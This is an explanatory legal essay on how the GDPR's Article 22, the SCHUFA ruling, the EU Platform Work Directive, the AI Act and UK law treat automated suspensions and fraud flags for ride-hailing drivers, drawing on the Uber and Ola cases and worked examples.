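Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, lists five kinds of automated decision: assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores, and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Most of these happen throughout the day and are not punishments. The price of one trip hardly matters to a driver, but the court considered the combined effect of the decisions. The claimants' statement, copied in the AI Incident Database, quotes the court as describing successive decisions, "each with financial consequences that determine the income they can earn".

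Uber and Ola objected that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, and that disclosing details of fraud detection would weaken their security. The security concern is real, since a driver who knew that five cancellations an hour triggered a flag could stop at four. But the court ruled that the companies could give partial information, so a complete refusal was neither necessary nor proportionate. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), they had to disclose the factors that went into a decision and their weights "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For example, Uber might have to say that cancellations counted for more than detours, without giving the exact formula.

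However, the Amsterdam court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone, and it refused one driver's request. Under this reading, the provision does not require a company to explain an algorithm if its staff genuinely review each case, even if the algorithm strongly influenced their decision. Metikoš argues that the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority adopted in 2020.

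### A penalty and a fine

Uber did not fully comply. In October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to give two drivers the required information, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A separate complaint on behalf of 171 French drivers led to a much larger penalty. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover, for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not informing drivers about them properly. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, describes two practices. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and it suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human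 involvement in either practice.

Uber is appealing. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated the suspended accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation for low ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and pointed out that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own count (PPC Land, 2026).

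In the 2023 ruling, the court objected to permanent removals for fraud because Uber couldn't show that its staff had played a meaningful part in the decisions. The regulator imposed the fine over the temporary suspensions that came first, in which no staff were involved. Even if staff reviewed every permanent removal for fraud, as Uber said, that wouldn't answer either objection.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

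The rule behind both decisions is Article 22, which a company can apply in five steps:

1. Has the company made a decision about a particular person?
2. Did it base the decision solely on automated processing?
3. Does the decision have legal effects, or affect the person in a similarly significant way?
4. If so, does an exception apply? There are three: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.
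5. If the exception is contract or consent, can the person have a human intervene, give her own view and contest the decision? If the exception is a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. The article is worded as an individual right, but lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) cite EU guidelines that treat it as a general prohibition. A company therefore can't wait for drivers to object.

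Most disputes are about the second step. The same guidelines, as Metikoš summarises them, require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator added that reviewers must use that authority when a case calls for it.

The exceptions are hard for companies to use with drivers. A driver who depends on an app for her income is not really free to refuse consent. The contract exception requires fully automatic decisions to be necessary, not just convenient, and Uber's claim that staff reviewed fraud cases suggests that it could run the business without them.

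That could change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, the proposal would let a company make a decision entirely by automated means even if a person could have made it.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

Article 22 would be easy to avoid if one company could produce a score and leave another to act on it. The EU Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it explained its method only in outline and argued that the lender had made the decision.

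The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the woman would have had nobody to ask how her score was calculated, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA denied making a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

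Under the ruling, the agency's score would not count as a decision under Article 22 if a lender used it as one factor among many and often departed from it. The clearest parallel to the case in ride-hailing would be a platform that buys fraud scores from an outside firm and suspends nearly every driver with a high score. It is less certain how far the ruling applies when one company both calculates the score and acts on it. In that situation, a court can ask whether the company's reviewers had any real influence on the decision, as the Amsterdam court did.

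### The Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, or any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule covers self-employed drivers as well as employees. It has no exception for contracts or consent, so a platform can't avoid it by changing its terms.

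The directive also requires that reviewers have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. These protections would have helped the examiners in Michigan and the clerks in Polish job centres, who had reasons to accept the computer's results. The platform must give drivers written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and drivers can ask the platform to review it.

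EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reported in August that they were still doing so. Until a country has adopted the rules, its drivers generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though Article 22 already protects them.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the design and use of the software rather than the individual decision. It treats AI systems as high-risk if employers or platforms use them to end working relationships, monitor performance or assign tasks according to a person's behaviour. Under Article 14, the company that builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The company that uses the system must assign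 this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

The AI Act does not require a person to approve each suspension. A platform could meet Article 14 by having a well-trained team monitor the software as a whole, and still break the Platform Work Directive because no person decided the individual case. The Act may also not apply to a simple rule written by people, such as a limit on cancellations, because that may not count as AI. The GDPR and the directive apply whether or not the software counts as AI.

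The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

### The UK's 2025 changes

Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in the UK, where the law has since become more permissive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law and allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances. The company must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and have a human intervene if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

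The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so British courts may still have to decide, as the Amsterdam court did, whether a human review was more than symbolic. If it was only symbolic, the suspension can be unlawful in the EU, whereas in the UK the company owes the driver these safeguards, which it can meet by reviewing the suspension on appeal.

### Three hard examples

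The table gives the likely result for three kinds of decision about a driver suspected of fraud. Courts have not settled most of these points. The table leaves out the AI Act because it doesn't determine who must make an individual decision.

| | GDPR in the EU | Platform Work Directive | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee approves a suspension in five seconds | Probably unlawful unless an exception applies | Probably unlawful | Probably allowed with safeguards |
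| Software suspends the driver until someone reviews the case | Unlawful in the Dutch regulator's view, unless an exception applies | Unlawful | Probably allowed with safeguards |
| A flag lowers the driver's priority for rides | Depends on the income lost | Depends on whether the harm is equivalent to a suspension | Allowed, with safeguards if the loss is significant |

Suppose software flags a driver for 12 suspicious detours, and an employee clicks "confirm" after five seconds. None of these laws sets a minimum review time, but five seconds is only long enough to read the score, not to compare 12 routes with that day's traffic or ask the driver about them. Reviewers also tend to defer to software, as the experiments on compliance alerts found, so a court would have good reason to call the approval symbolic.

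The company could try to prove otherwise by showing that the screen displayed all the relevant evidence, that staff regularly rejected flags, and that they spent longer on doubtful cases. Uber lost in 2023 partly because it produced no such figures. A click alone would probably not satisfy the directive, even though the text requires only that a human being "take" the decision, because a reviewer who has no time to find a reason to override the software can't use the authority the directive gives him. If the employee dismissed the flag after five seconds, the speed of the review would not be a legal problem, since the driver would keep working.

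Suppose the software suspends a driver pending review at 6 p.m. on Friday and an employee clears her on Monday morning. If she normally earns €150 a day at weekends, she has lost at least €300. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court considered that a temporary block had no lasting effect and so fell outside Article 22. The Dutch regulator took the opposite view in 2026, because a suspended driver can't earn. The regulator's reasoning is more convincing for a lost weekend, although a ten-minute block might still be too minor to fall under Article 22.

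The platform's best defence, that it has to stop fraud at once, is weak for inflated fares. If a driver adds €5 to each of two trips an hour, waiting two hours for a reviewer costs passengers €20, which the platform can refund and deduct from her next payment. It could also withhold the disputed fares and let her keep driving. The defence is much stronger if a stranger seems to be using her account, because passengers could be in danger. Even then, an exception under the GDPR would require a way for her to reach a person and object. Under the directive, a person must make the decision to suspend, so a platform that wants to block accounts at night will need someone on duty.

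Some flags leave the driver's account open but lower her priority, so the software offers nearby rides to other drivers first. If she loses one ride a month, the effect is hardly significant. If she normally gets 20 rides a day at €12 each and now gets 17, she loses €36 a day, or about €720 over 20 working days. The Amsterdam court's reasoning about successive decisions suggests that a judge should add up these losses rather than look at each ride separately. Under the directive, a large enough loss could count as "equivalent detriment", and a person would then have to make the decision to lower her priority.

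A pending class action may test part of this. Stichting WIE International argues in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie (art. 3:305A BW)* that Uber's automatic ride allocation and pay both break Article 22. It cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample earned less per hour as a result, losing €7,508 a year on average. These are the claimant's figures, and they cover Uber's system as a whole, so they don't show what a fraud flag alone would cost a driver.

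A driver is less likely to notice a lower priority than a suspension, because she sees only fewer offers, which could equally be due to a quiet evening or more drivers nearby. She would need the platform's records to identify the cause, but she has little reason to ask for them unless she suspects that the platform has flagged her.
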